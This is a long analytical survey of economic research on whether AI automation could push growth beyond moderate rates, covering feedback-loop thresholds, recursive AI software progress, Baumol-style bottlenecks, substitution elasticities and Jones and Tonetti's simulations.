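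The 5% matters a lot in this result. With β at 1, full automation of software research is just enough to keep software improving at its initial pace, since each doubling makes further progress twice as hard but also doubles the number of AI researchers. Better chips and more spending on them add still more AI researchers, so software progress speeds up. That helps AI improve chips, which speeds up software progress further.

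Like any model of explosive growth, this one must stop describing the real economy before that date, but the growth rate would pass 10% well before then.

With less automation, growth doesn't explode but can still rise a lot. In the model, the long-run growth rate doubles when AI does about 8% of tasks in every sector, and growth becomes explosive at about 13%. The two percentages are close because the rounds of feedback add up. If each round is F times as large as the one before, the total effect of an outside push, such as growth in the number of human workers, is eventually its direct effect times 1 + F + F² + …, which equals 1/(1−F) when F is below 1.

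| Tasks AI performs in every sector | Size of each round relative to the last (F) | Total effect of an outside push |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 times |
| 5% | 0.38 | 1.6 times |
| 8% | 0.60 | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 0.75 | 4 times |
| 12% | 0.90 | 10 times |
| 13% | 0.98 | 50 times |
| 14% | 1.06 | No limit |

Long-run growth rises by slightly less than the last column suggests, because human work counts for less as AI takes over more tasks.

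Doubling a 2% growth rate gives 4%, the top of the moderate range. So if this model is right, growth can stay moderate for a century only if automation stays at or below about 8% of tasks or something outside the model holds it back. If an economy automated one more percentage point of tasks each year, it would go from doubled growth to explosive growth in five years, and it is hard to see why automation would stop between those two levels.

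Growth can also leave the moderate range without being explosive. With 10% automation in every sector, the sum is about 0.75, well below 1, so growth doesn't keep speeding up. But the growth rate at any given time also depends on the starting growth rates, and software and chips already improve far faster than the economy grows. When AI does a tenth of all tasks, some of that rapid improvement directly raises output growth, even if the boost then gradually fades.

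A simplified version of the model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that in a year software efficiency triples, chips improve 35% and other technology improves 1.3%, while the number of people stays constant and AI does 10% of the tasks everywhere. Output then grows about 16% in the first year and between 8% and 9% in the tenth, averaging about 10% over the decade. A decade averaging more than 10% counts as radical transformation, so this case is at the threshold. If the number of people never grew again, growth would eventually fall towards zero, so a century could contain a decade of radical transformation and still end in near-stagnation.

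### A loop confined to AI software

A faster loop might run entirely inside AI companies. Developers can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while better chips require factories that take years to build. Several papers from 2026 therefore examine whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed number of human researchers.

Chan and colleagues give the simplest version. Let A be the quality of AI software. If AI does all the research, then software twice as good provides twice as much research labour, so L is proportional to A. Putting this into the idea production function gives

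growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is below 1, it slows down.

The paper averages estimates from three areas of AI to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI software is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start.

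The value of 1.40 for λ is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas most models assume some duplication of effort. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17, a modest delay. The uncertainty about r matters much more, because the 90% ranges for two of the three areas include values below 1.

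An r slightly below 1 would still allow rapid progress for a while. With r at 0.9 and λ at 1, each doubling takes 8% longer than the last, so the tenth takes nine months. Those ten doublings would make AI software a thousand times better in about five and a half years, while its rate of improvement fell by half.

These calculations start from full automation of AI research. Tadepalli instead models AI taking over the tasks gradually, and finds that two kinds of progress both have to be fast enough: capability, the share of research tasks AI can perform, and efficiency, the research each unit of computing power delivers on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the whole process. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to cover more and more tasks.

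Tadepalli measures capability using tests of the longest tasks AI can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in the tests, he infers that each doubling automates around 60% of the work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this progress that came from more computing power, he estimates the returns on capability at 3.45, where anything above 1 is enough. The returns on efficiency are lower, at 1.07.

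Both returns were above 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it only reflects the input ranges he chose. The simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

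Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure whether the loop is already strong enough, using an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index rose 16 points between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and its Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is a compounded gain of about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold.

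By this measure the loop isn't yet strong enough, especially since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and the researchers see signs that each point is becoming more valuable. Survey answers are also a poor substitute for measuring research productivity, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of how far away the threshold is.

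They also show why an acceleration could be brief. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if it makes that step 100 times as efficient, training as a whole becomes less than twice as efficient. Unless AI also became able to improve the other step, progress would look explosive for a while and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt.

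### Delays, luck and infinite growth

In the equations so far, each improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, training a new AI model can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this delay changes the mathematics.

Ord uses "generation time" to mean how long one cycle of the loop takes. Suppose that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, and then, running twice as fast, do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if a cycle can never take less than, say, a week, only a limited number of cycles fit before any date, so capability can't become infinite by then, however large the improvement in each cycle. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the generation time could shrink arbitrarily close to zero, so he treats growth that is faster than exponential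 but never infinite as the default outcome of a strong loop.

This makes a literal singularity less plausible but does little to make moderate growth more plausible. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, also find that any fixed delay prevents AI capability from becoming infinite. In their model with a delay, the growth rate itself still eventually multiplies by about r during each delay. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, it would rise almost fourfold every year. Radical transformation as defined here needs only 10% growth, so the loop wouldn't have to approach infinity to cause it.

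Li and colleagues also let improvements arrive at random times. The threshold stays at r = 1, but the date of the explosion becomes uncertain, even for someone who knows every parameter. If each breakthrough doubles the quality of AI software, and λ and β take the values from Chan and colleagues, the formulas imply that the standard deviation of the time remaining is about 37% of its expected length, however near the explosion is. Li and colleagues present their figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

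### From better software to higher incomes

Explosive progress in AI software would not necessarily make income grow explosively. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become extremely good at tasks whose results can be checked quickly and reliably, such as making code run faster, but remain much less useful for running a hospital.

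The growth model can be used to compare the two cases roughly. If AI does 5% of the tasks in production, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises output by about 41% after other capital has adjusted. If AI does half of the tasks, the same increase raises output about 32-fold. Over ten years, output would grow by 3.5% a year in the first case and 41% a year in the second. An explosion confined to software could therefore fit into a century of moderate growth, provided that AI remained unable to do most other work.

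That seems unlikely to last long, because vastly more capable AI systems would also be better at finding ways to automate other tasks. But it could delay the effect on income. The loop in the wider economy depends on AI doing research on chips and other technology as well.

### How far to trust the thresholds

The most obvious simplification behind the 13% figure is a fixed level of automation. AI's share of tasks has been rising, and each new task it takes over raises output further, an effect the condition leaves out. Growth could therefore accelerate for a time before automation reaches 13%, but it could slow again if AI stopped taking over new tasks at 10%.

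It is also hard to tell how much automation has already happened. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, and that by August AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. Neither number is the fS in the condition, because in a model of this kind the fraction of tasks AI performs equals its share of total spending on work by people and AI. A task that becomes very cheap may account for most of the code but very little of the spending.

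The condition also assumes that AI labour can substitute for human labour fairly easily. If AI does 13% of the tasks in production, a thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies output by about 2.5 and a millionfold increase by about 6, and output has no ceiling. People still do the other 87% of tasks, but additional AI work makes up for the shortage of human work. If every task were essential, output would reach a limit that only further automation could raise. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough, so the dispute is partly about how fast automation would advance.

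The data are a bigger weakness than the algebra. Two-thirds of the sum comes from a single estimate, the β of 0.2 for chips. The threshold for equal automation would rise from 13% to 20% if the true value were 0.4, and to 28% if it were 1. AI researchers would also achieve less than the estimate implies if they didn't get extra equipment, and scarce computing power could limit software research in the same way.

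Raising r for software from 0.83 to 1.89, the lowest and highest central estimates in the earlier comparison, only lowers the threshold for equal automation from about 14% to 12%. The difference matters much more if AI automates only software research. In that case, an r of 0.83 would make an explosion impossible, while an r of 1.89 would cause one with just over half of the tasks automated.

The 2026 papers are also less independent than their number suggests. Several share authors, and Li and colleagues take their parameters directly from Chan and colleagues, who took theirs from one set of estimates. Economists have mostly tested the underlying equation on economies and industries that grew far more slowly than these papers predict, so nobody knows whether it would still hold with millions of AI researchers.

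## How unautomated tasks hold growth back

The 13% threshold for explosive growth assumes that extra AI work can make up for a shortage of human work. Many economists doubt this, because most products need several kinds of work at once. A hospital with unlimited software still needs nurses. If people must still do some essential tasks, growth could stay moderate even if AI becomes extraordinarily productive at everything else.

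### The Baumol effect

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet needs as many musicians and as much playing time as it did in Beethoven's day. Factory workers had become far more productive since then, and their pay had risen. Orchestras had to raise pay too or lose musicians to other jobs, so concerts became more expensive relative to manufactured goods. The same thing happens in schools and hospitals. Sectors with slow productivity growth therefore take a rising share of spending and reduce overall growth, which economists call the Baumol effect.

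Sectors with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that TFP in American farming grew 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, roughly a tenfold rise, compared with 1.2% a year in private business as a whole. But farming is now only about 1% of GDP, so another tenfold rise would hardly affect average income. Manufacturing has also shrunk, from more than a quarter of American GDP in the early 1950s to about a tenth. Productivity growth is only part of the explanation, since people can only eat so much and imports replaced some American factories.

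A simple example shows how much unautomated tasks can slow growth. Suppose people always want one hour of care with each factory-made item, and a fixed workforce is initially split evenly between factories and care. Productivity grows 4% a year in the factories and never changes in care, so overall growth starts at 2%. After 50 years, making an item takes about a seventh of the labour it used to, the factories employ only 12% of workers, and overall growth has fallen to 0.5%. Total output has risen by 75%, but it can never exceed twice its starting level, because each item would still require an hour of care even if making it took no labour.

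### What unlimited output of some tasks is worth

Growth models express this kind of limit through the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Let X be the output of the tasks that AI does, H the output of all other tasks, and Y total output. Then

Y^ρ = a × X^ρ + b × H^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights a and b reflect how much each group of tasks matters. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks as X grows. As X goes to infinity, its term falls to zero, but the H term remains and keeps total output finite.

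With σ at 0.5, ρ is −1. Suppose both weights are one half, and X and H both start at 1, so that total output is 1. Raising X to 10 raises output only to 1.82, and raising X to 1,000 raises it to just under its ceiling of 2. The share of spending on AI's tasks falls from 50% to 9% when X is 10, and to 0.1% when X is 1,000. This is the Baumol effect again, because the price of AI's tasks falls by more than their quantity rises. With σ at 1, the spending share would never change and output would have no ceiling.

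The same equation gives the gain from making some tasks infinitely productive. In a competitive economy, a task's share of spending equals its term divided by Y^ρ. If AI's tasks have a share s, the term for the other tasks is (1 − s) × Y^ρ. Infinite productivity removes AI's term and leaves only this one, so the new Y^ρ is 1 − s times the old. Solving for Y gives

new output / old output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

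Jones and Tonetti work through two cases, software and cognitive work. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so s is 0.02. About two-thirds of GDP goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third.

The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. But infinitely productive tasks no longer need workers or equipment, which could move to the remaining tasks. If they were equally useful there, output of those tasks would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the exponent would become 1/(1−σ). The table shows how many times its old level output reaches in each case:

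| σ | Software, nothing moves | Software, resources move | Cognitive work, nothing moves | Cognitive work, resources move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 38 | 58 |

Making software infinitely productive would add little to output at any plausible value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In a talk in May 2026, Charles Jones put the gain at 2%. For cognitive work, a third of the economy, the gain depends heavily on σ. If no resources move between tasks, infinite productivity in cognitive work would be worth about nine years of ordinary 2% growth when σ is 0.3, and about 60 years when σ is 0.75.

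A century's growth also depends on how quickly the gain arrives. Suppose AI takes over all cognitive work within a decade while the economy otherwise keeps growing 2% a year. With σ at 0.3, growth in that decade averages about 4% if resources stay where they are and 8% if they move freely. With σ at 0.5, the figures are about 6% and just over 10%, and the last counts as radical transformation. Displaced accountants can't all become good electricians within ten years, so growth would probably fall between the two figures in each case. Either way the gain happens once, and even a 2.25-fold increase adds only 0.8 percentage points a year when spread over a century.

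These figures leave out what infinite cognitive work would do for research, which could raise growth again.

### Evidence from computers and from estimates of σ

Computers show what happens when one input becomes vastly more abundant. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of American private business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3%, although a chip now has around 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it got cheaper.

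This is good evidence that σ is below 1, especially since computers also took over new tasks during that time, which alone would have raised their share. It is weaker evidence about σ's exact value. The rise in the 1990s shows that new uses can outweigh falling prices for several years. The figures also come from a 2024 data release, which predates most of the spending on AI data centres.

Radiology is a smaller example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists today, and they earn more. Jones argues that radiologists do much more than read scans, so automating part of their job made the rest more valuable. He expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because AI could take over their whole job.

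Most direct estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour across a whole firm or economy, rather than σ between tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of studies by Gechert and colleagues (2022) that supports a mean of 0.3, as well as estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young (2025) and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval (2021).

These capital–labour estimates are an upper limit on σ between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's model. When machines become cheaper, a firm uses more of them in tasks they already do and also gives them some tasks that people used to do. The estimates include both responses, but σ between tasks measures only the first. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which is consistent with the estimates, but an upper limit isn't enough to confirm that value.

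Estimates of substitution between tasks are rarer. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo's *Tasks at Work* (2026) studies automation and wages with a task-based model. According to a summary by Empirical Economics of AI, the paper takes its elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.5, from a 2020 study by Humlum, and its elasticity between sectors, 0.3, from Buera and colleagues (2021).

Even a perfect estimate for one factory might not apply to the whole economy. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, describes the economist Hendrik Houthakker's 1955 result that an economy can have an elasticity of 1 even if its individual producers cannot substitute capital for labour at all. This is possible because output shifts between producers that use different proportions of capital and labour.

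The same applies to AI. *Comment on Barnett 2025* models an economy in which two sectors use remote and non-remote work in different proportions. How easily remote work replaces other work then depends partly on how willing consumers are to switch between the two sectors' products. For example, people might not want a house built by software without robots, but they might spend less on houses and more on virtual entertainment.

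An elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.3 to 0.7 between cognitive and other work seems reasonable. Across that range, infinite cognitive work would raise output by between 19% and about 160% if no resources moved between the two kinds of work. The evidence is strong enough to rule out unlimited output from partial automation, but not to determine how large the limited gain would be.

### Bottlenecks inside research

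Research consists of many tasks too, and some are hard to speed up. A new drug needs laboratory tests and clinical trials as well as a promising molecule. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies the task model to a laboratory or company with a fixed research budget. In this model, the speed of progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and how easily one research task can substitute for another (σ).

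The laboratory can shift the money AI saves to its remaining tasks, so his results match the version of the formula in which resources move. About two-thirds of research spending goes to people and one-third to machines, buildings and materials. With σ at 0.5, making everything in that third infinitely productive would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of that third, because the rest consists of things like telescopes and laboratory buildings, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

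AI matters more when it takes over tasks that people now do. With σ at 0.5 and infinitely productive machines, progress would be

- 4 times as fast if AI took over a quarter of human research tasks
- 9 times as fast if it took over half
- 225 times as fast if it took over 90%

A tenfold acceleration therefore requires AI to do more than half of current human research tasks, however well it does them. If AI does 60% of the tasks, machines need to be about 100 times as productive as today's, but if it does 80%, they need to be only about 10 times as productive. Benjamin Jones concludes that the breadth of AI's abilities matters more than extreme intelligence at a few tasks.

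A 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields gives some direct support for a σ of 0.5. Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones estimated how the output of research teams depends on their members, and their estimate for the median field corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. But the study compared teams with different people, not different machines, so it applies to AI only if the same pattern holds for both. The predicted speed of progress is also sensitive to σ. If infinitely productive AI did half of human research tasks, progress would be less than 5 times as fast at a σ of 0.3 and 27 times as fast at a σ of two-thirds.

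Less formal evidence comes from past cases in which computers sped up one task far more than the work it was part of. A computer can run in a minute a statistical analysis that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced millions of times faster. Charles Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, made one important step in drug design vastly quicker without speeding up the whole process nearly as much.

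That last task may soon be automated too. *AI in Science* assumes that some research tasks, such as weighing trade-offs when data are scarce, require human judgement, but this assumption could become outdated. Experiments are a more durable bottleneck, because cells take time to grow and patients to recover.

Blekhman argues in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that the main delays in biomedical research are physical, institutional and human. Getting a grant, for example, takes 12 to 18 months. Institutional delays like this one may not last a century, because institutions can change their rules faster than biologists can change cells.

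The effect of faster research on income also fades if ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose human research stays at today's level and AI makes it permanently nine times as fast. With β at 3.1 and the other values used earlier, income rises about sevenfold over a century, an average of 2% a year. Growth averages up to 8.6% a year in the first decade and then slows. If AI makes research 225 times as fast, income rises about 39-fold, an average of 3.7% a year. But growth in the first decade could exceed 25% a year, so the century would include radical transformation despite its moderate average.

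Both calculations assume that faster research raises productivity across the whole economy. Benjamin Jones warns of a "double bottleneck", in which slow tasks hold back progress within each field and slow fields hold back the economy. The second bottleneck arises because better software can't fully make up for a lack of better medicine or housing. A tenfold increase in economic growth would therefore require AI to overcome bottlenecks in most kinds of research.

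In his more modest scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%. If that lasted a century, living standards would rise about 13-fold instead of sixfold. People's lives would change enormously, though growth would still be moderate, at well below 4% a year. Sustaining that rate would require AI's contribution to research to keep growing, because the effect of a single improvement on growth fades.

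### The race between automation and bottlenecks

All these limits depend on which tasks remain for people. The bottlenecks disappear if AI and robots eventually do every task, but if people always have to do some, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

Jones and Tonetti consider the case where AI can never do 5% of tasks. With σ at 0.3, if AI became infinitely productive at the rest and output of the unautomated tasks stayed the same, total output would rise only 3.6-fold. If all the freed workers and equipment moved into the unautomated tasks and were equally useful there, it would rise about 72-fold. Spread over a century, the larger gain alone would mean average growth of 4.4% a year.

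A more likely possibility is that the human share keeps shrinking without reaching zero for a long time. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that explosive growth can survive bottlenecks if this share falls fast enough relative to the growth of AI labour. The task model shows how fast that is. Suppose AI labour is unlimited, people do a fraction u of tasks, and L workers divide their time equally among them. Each task then gets L/u workers. If people are equally productive at every task, total output is at most

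highest possible output = L / u^(1/(1−σ))

Halving u raises this ceiling 2.7-fold with σ at 0.3 and fourfold with σ at 0.5. Automation helps by removing bottlenecks and also by concentrating workers on the ones that remain. For people not to hold output back, the ceiling must rise at least as fast as AI labour, so the condition is

yearly fall in u ≥ (1−σ) × yearly growth of AI labour

This holds for continuously compounded rates. The table converts it to ordinary yearly changes and shows how much of the remaining human work AI would have to take over each year:

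| Growth of AI labour in a year | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 17% | 12% | 6% |
| Doubles | 38% | 29% | 16% |
| Rises tenfold | 80% | 68% | 44% |

In an explosion, the growth rate of AI labour keeps rising, so AI has to take over a larger part of the remaining work each year. Output can become infinite at some date only if the human share has reached zero by then. A sustained rise to 10% annual growth is much less demanding.

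With σ at 0.3 or 0.5, even the top row of the table requires faster automation than in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did a third of tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the computer industry, the rate was about 4% a year from 1987 to 2017. With σ at 0.3, a rate of 1.7% raises the ceiling by about 2.4% a year, close to the actual growth in income.

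They also calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, even if existing machines had kept improving. Improving the machines that do a fixed set of tasks would have raised productivity less and less.

These estimates are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked an AI research tool, OpenAI's Deep Research, to list essential tasks in each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation was half as fast as they estimate, machines improved barely faster than people, and most of their explanation for past growth disappears. With σ at 0.5, stopping automation would have eliminated 134% of productivity growth. Productivity would then have fallen even though machines were still getting better, which is hard to believe.

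Automation may be much faster in AI research. As discussed earlier, Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work every 131 days, which would leave 8% of it after a year. With σ at 0.3, this would let AI labour grow up to 38-fold a year without people holding research back. But the estimate comes from tests of well-defined tasks, and success on a test doesn't mean a company can hand over the real work. AI research could be automated fast enough for an explosion in AI software while the wider economy is automated far too slowly for one.

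### Will bottlenecks attract their own solutions?

Automation may speed up because bottlenecks are profitable to remove. As other things get cheaper, the remaining human tasks take a larger share of spending, so a machine that can do them becomes more valuable. Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti leave out this incentive. In their model, new ideas improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern, and firms can't direct research towards the tasks that hold them back most.

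*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at a task by collecting data from doing it. When tasks can't easily replace each other, firms put more capital into the tasks where machines have the least data. Machines then improve at those tasks too, so automation keeps rising instead of stopping at the easy ones.

But the prospect of profit doesn't always get a task automated quickly. Families and governments have spent heavily on childcare and care for the elderly for decades, and machines still do little of either. Charles Jones points out that driverless cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they completed a desert race in 2005, although the market for them was always obviously huge. Incentives probably shorten such delays, but we can't tell from them how long the hardest tasks will take to automate.

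Demirer criticises task models for treating tasks as independent, when the largest gains are likely to come from reorganising production. A company might redesign a product so that it no longer needs a difficult manual step. This would remove a bottleneck even if no machine could do that step, so lists of tasks AI can't do may overstate how much AI is held back.

AI could also make people better at the tasks they keep. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at each task by only 0.5% a year. Coey suggests that people and machines may often do bottleneck tasks together, so better machines would make people more productive at those tasks. If AI tools helped nurses, builders and teachers become 2% more productive every year, output could keep growing 2% a year with no further automation. This is one of the few ways permanent bottlenecks would produce steady moderate growth instead of stagnation,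 although nothing in the model would fix the rate at 2%.

### Is AI too different for past estimates?

The estimates of σ, which measures how easily capital replaces workers, come from an economy of specialised machines. A loom can't treat a patient, so buying more looms soon runs into diminishing returns. AI with capable robots might do almost any job, and Coey suggests treating it as a new kind of labour that a company can produce. In that case, the past estimates could be much too low.

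But general-purpose AI mainly changes how many tasks remain for people, not necessarily how much the economy needs each task. In Jones and Tonetti's model, σ describes only substitution between tasks. Within a task, machines can already replace people completely if they are cheap enough. A robot nurse, for example, would end the shortage of nurses without making software a better substitute for nursing. The low estimates of σ could therefore remain correct but no longer matter if AI did every task.

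The disagreement is therefore mostly about timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies to Jones and Tonetti by forecasting growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Charles Jones considers, and attributes the gap to earlier automation. That is more a reason to think the bottlenecks won't last than evidence of an error in the bottleneck argument.

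Coey also suggests that AI could raise the returns to research, for example by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, but admits that the evidence so far is mostly anecdotal.

### Work that people want other people to do

Some tasks may stay unautomated because customers prefer that people do them. Charles Jones gives the examples of arts, music and sports, which people might continue to value for the human involvement. Computers have been better than any human at chess for decades, but audiences still watch human champions.

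Such preferences could keep measured growth moderate even if machines became almost unlimited. Suppose services that only people can provide make up 10% of spending, the output of those services never changes, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between them and everything else is 0.5. If output of everything else rises a thousandfold over a century, total real income rises about tenfold, an average of 2.3% a year. Growth averages about 6% in the first decade, so the century counts as moderate. By the end, 99% of spending goes to the services that only people can provide.

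Few people would stay in other jobs if human services paid that well. If those services started with one in six workers and everyone else moved into them, their output could rise sixfold. Average growth would then be about 4.1% a year, slightly above the moderate range. With σ above 1, people would readily replace live performances with machine-made goods, and their taste for human work would not limit growth.

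Preferences of this kind slow the growth of total income without slowing the growth of what machines produce. Statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending, so a thousandfold rise in the output of goods counts for less as spending shifts to human services. The number of robots, their energy use and the pace of scientific discovery could all still rise explosively.

When production or research includes a task that humans must do, that task can hold back everything that depends on it. For example, a rule that a human engineer must check every chip design could delay a chip factory, whereas people's taste for live music wouldn't.

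## Growth paths that stay moderate for a century

Bottlenecks can slow explosive growth in an economy where machines do much of the research, without preventing it. Jones and Tonetti have made the most detailed attempt to simulate growth under such bottlenecks. They start from their estimates of past automation and assume that automation continues, with AI as its latest form. They revised their numbers several times during 2026, and the revisions show which results are fragile.

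### What machines added to past growth

When a firm hands a task from a worker to a machine, the switch itself saves almost nothing. Firms switch once the machine becomes slightly cheaper, so at that moment the two cost about the same. The gain comes over the following decades, because the machine keeps improving while people get better at the task slowly or not at all. Jones and Tonetti therefore split productivity growth into two parts:

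TFP growth = baseline + machines' share of costs × machines' lead

The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline covers people's improvement and everything else, such as better allocation of resources.

In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew 1.2% a year and machines' share of costs averaged 35%. Jones and Tonetti calculate the baseline from labour's effective productivity (output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income), which grew 2.3% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, so workers could concentrate on fewer tasks. With σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3, that alone should have raised labour's effective productivity by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year. This leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year, 1.3 percentage points below TFP growth. Machines' lead must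 then have been about 3.6 percentage points a year, since 0.35 × 3.6 is roughly 1.3.

On these numbers, improving machines account for essentially all of the productivity growth. The same equation explains why stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 87% of that growth. Machines' share of costs would have fallen to almost zero by 2023 instead of rising to 42%, because the tasks they already did would have become very cheap.

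| Industry | Automation stops in | Actual TFP growth a year | Minimum share of growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private business | 1950 | 1.2% | 87% |
| Farming | 1950 | 3.3% | 28% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 1.7% | 57% |
| Retail | 1987 | 1.7% | 50% |
| Software | 1987 | 1.8% | 50% |
| Computers | 1987 | 12.8% | 20% |

The losses since 1987 are smaller partly because they have had less time to build up. All of these figures are minimums if machines tend to take over the tasks at which people are least productive. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, are often easy for machines, and vice versa.

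### A chatbot as economic historian

Everything in Jones and Tonetti's accounting except the pace of automation comes from official statistics. For that pace, they used OpenAI's Deep Research, which listed 100 to 150 tasks per industry, such as assembling engines and attaching tyres in car making. They then averaged the chatbot's estimates of how much of each task machines did in 1957, 1967 and so on.

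Asking a chatbot is an easy but rough way to estimate numbers that nobody recorded. The printed instructions for motor vehicles refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version. The authors used Google's Gemini as a second source, but the March paper has no margins of error. They plan to obtain these by repeating the queries many times. In January they called their use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results.

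The estimate also depends on σ. If σ is 0.1, stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 57% of later growth, compared with 87% if σ is 0.3. Halving the assumed automation rate weakens the result more, because it cuts machines' minimum lead from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Better measurement would probably change these percentages, but the broad claim that growth depended on machines taking over new tasks seems likely to hold.

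### Two simulated futures

In the simulations, society also spends part of its output on research. The resulting ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The extra output funds more research. The simulations set β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 3, close to the estimate for the whole American economy, and assume that population grows 1% a year.

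In one simulation, machines keep their historical lead of 3.6 points a year. In the other, every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry, where the lead was 9.5 points. Jones presented updated results in May 2026:

| Year | Growth if AI continues past patterns | Income compared with steady 2% growth | Growth if all machines match the computer industry | Income compared with steady 2% growth |
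|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | – | – | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| 2040 | 2.3% | 1.04 times | 13% | 3.2 times |
| 2060 | 2.6% | 1.15 times | Infinite before this date | – |
| 2080 | 3.0% | 1.38 times | – | – |

The first future is well within the moderate range. Income in 2080 is about 4.5 times its 2020 level, so growth would have to average more than 6% a year from 2080 to 2120 for the average over the whole century to exceed 4%.

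The second is a radical transformation. Growth averages about 10% a year in the 2030s and nearly 25% in the 2040s, when income reaches 23.5 times what it would have been under steady growth. Income becomes infinite only if no task permanently requires people. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth at 4.7%, a rate the American economy has not come close to, so the simulation's dates make more sense as years since a switch to faster automation, which may not have happened yet.

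Jones and Tonetti consider their two cases extremes and expect something in between, but the fast case isn't an upper limit. Its lead of 9.5 points is far below the 35% a year by which transistor counts on chips grew, although Jones labels the case "Moore's Law everywhere" in his slides. It is even further below recent progress in AI software.

### Three endings that look alike for 75 years

History can't tell us whether machines will eventually do everything, so Jones and Tonetti ran each simulation with three different endings.

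If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Nearly all income then goes to workers, because their work is the only scarce input.

If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes and nearly all income goes to the owners of machines. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), which summarizes a February talk by Jones and Tonetti, reports that in this case income becomes infinite in about two centuries.

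In the intermediate case, the fraction of tasks people do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Capital's share of income settles at a little over a third, close to its present level, and growth depends on how strongly ideas and output feed back into each other.

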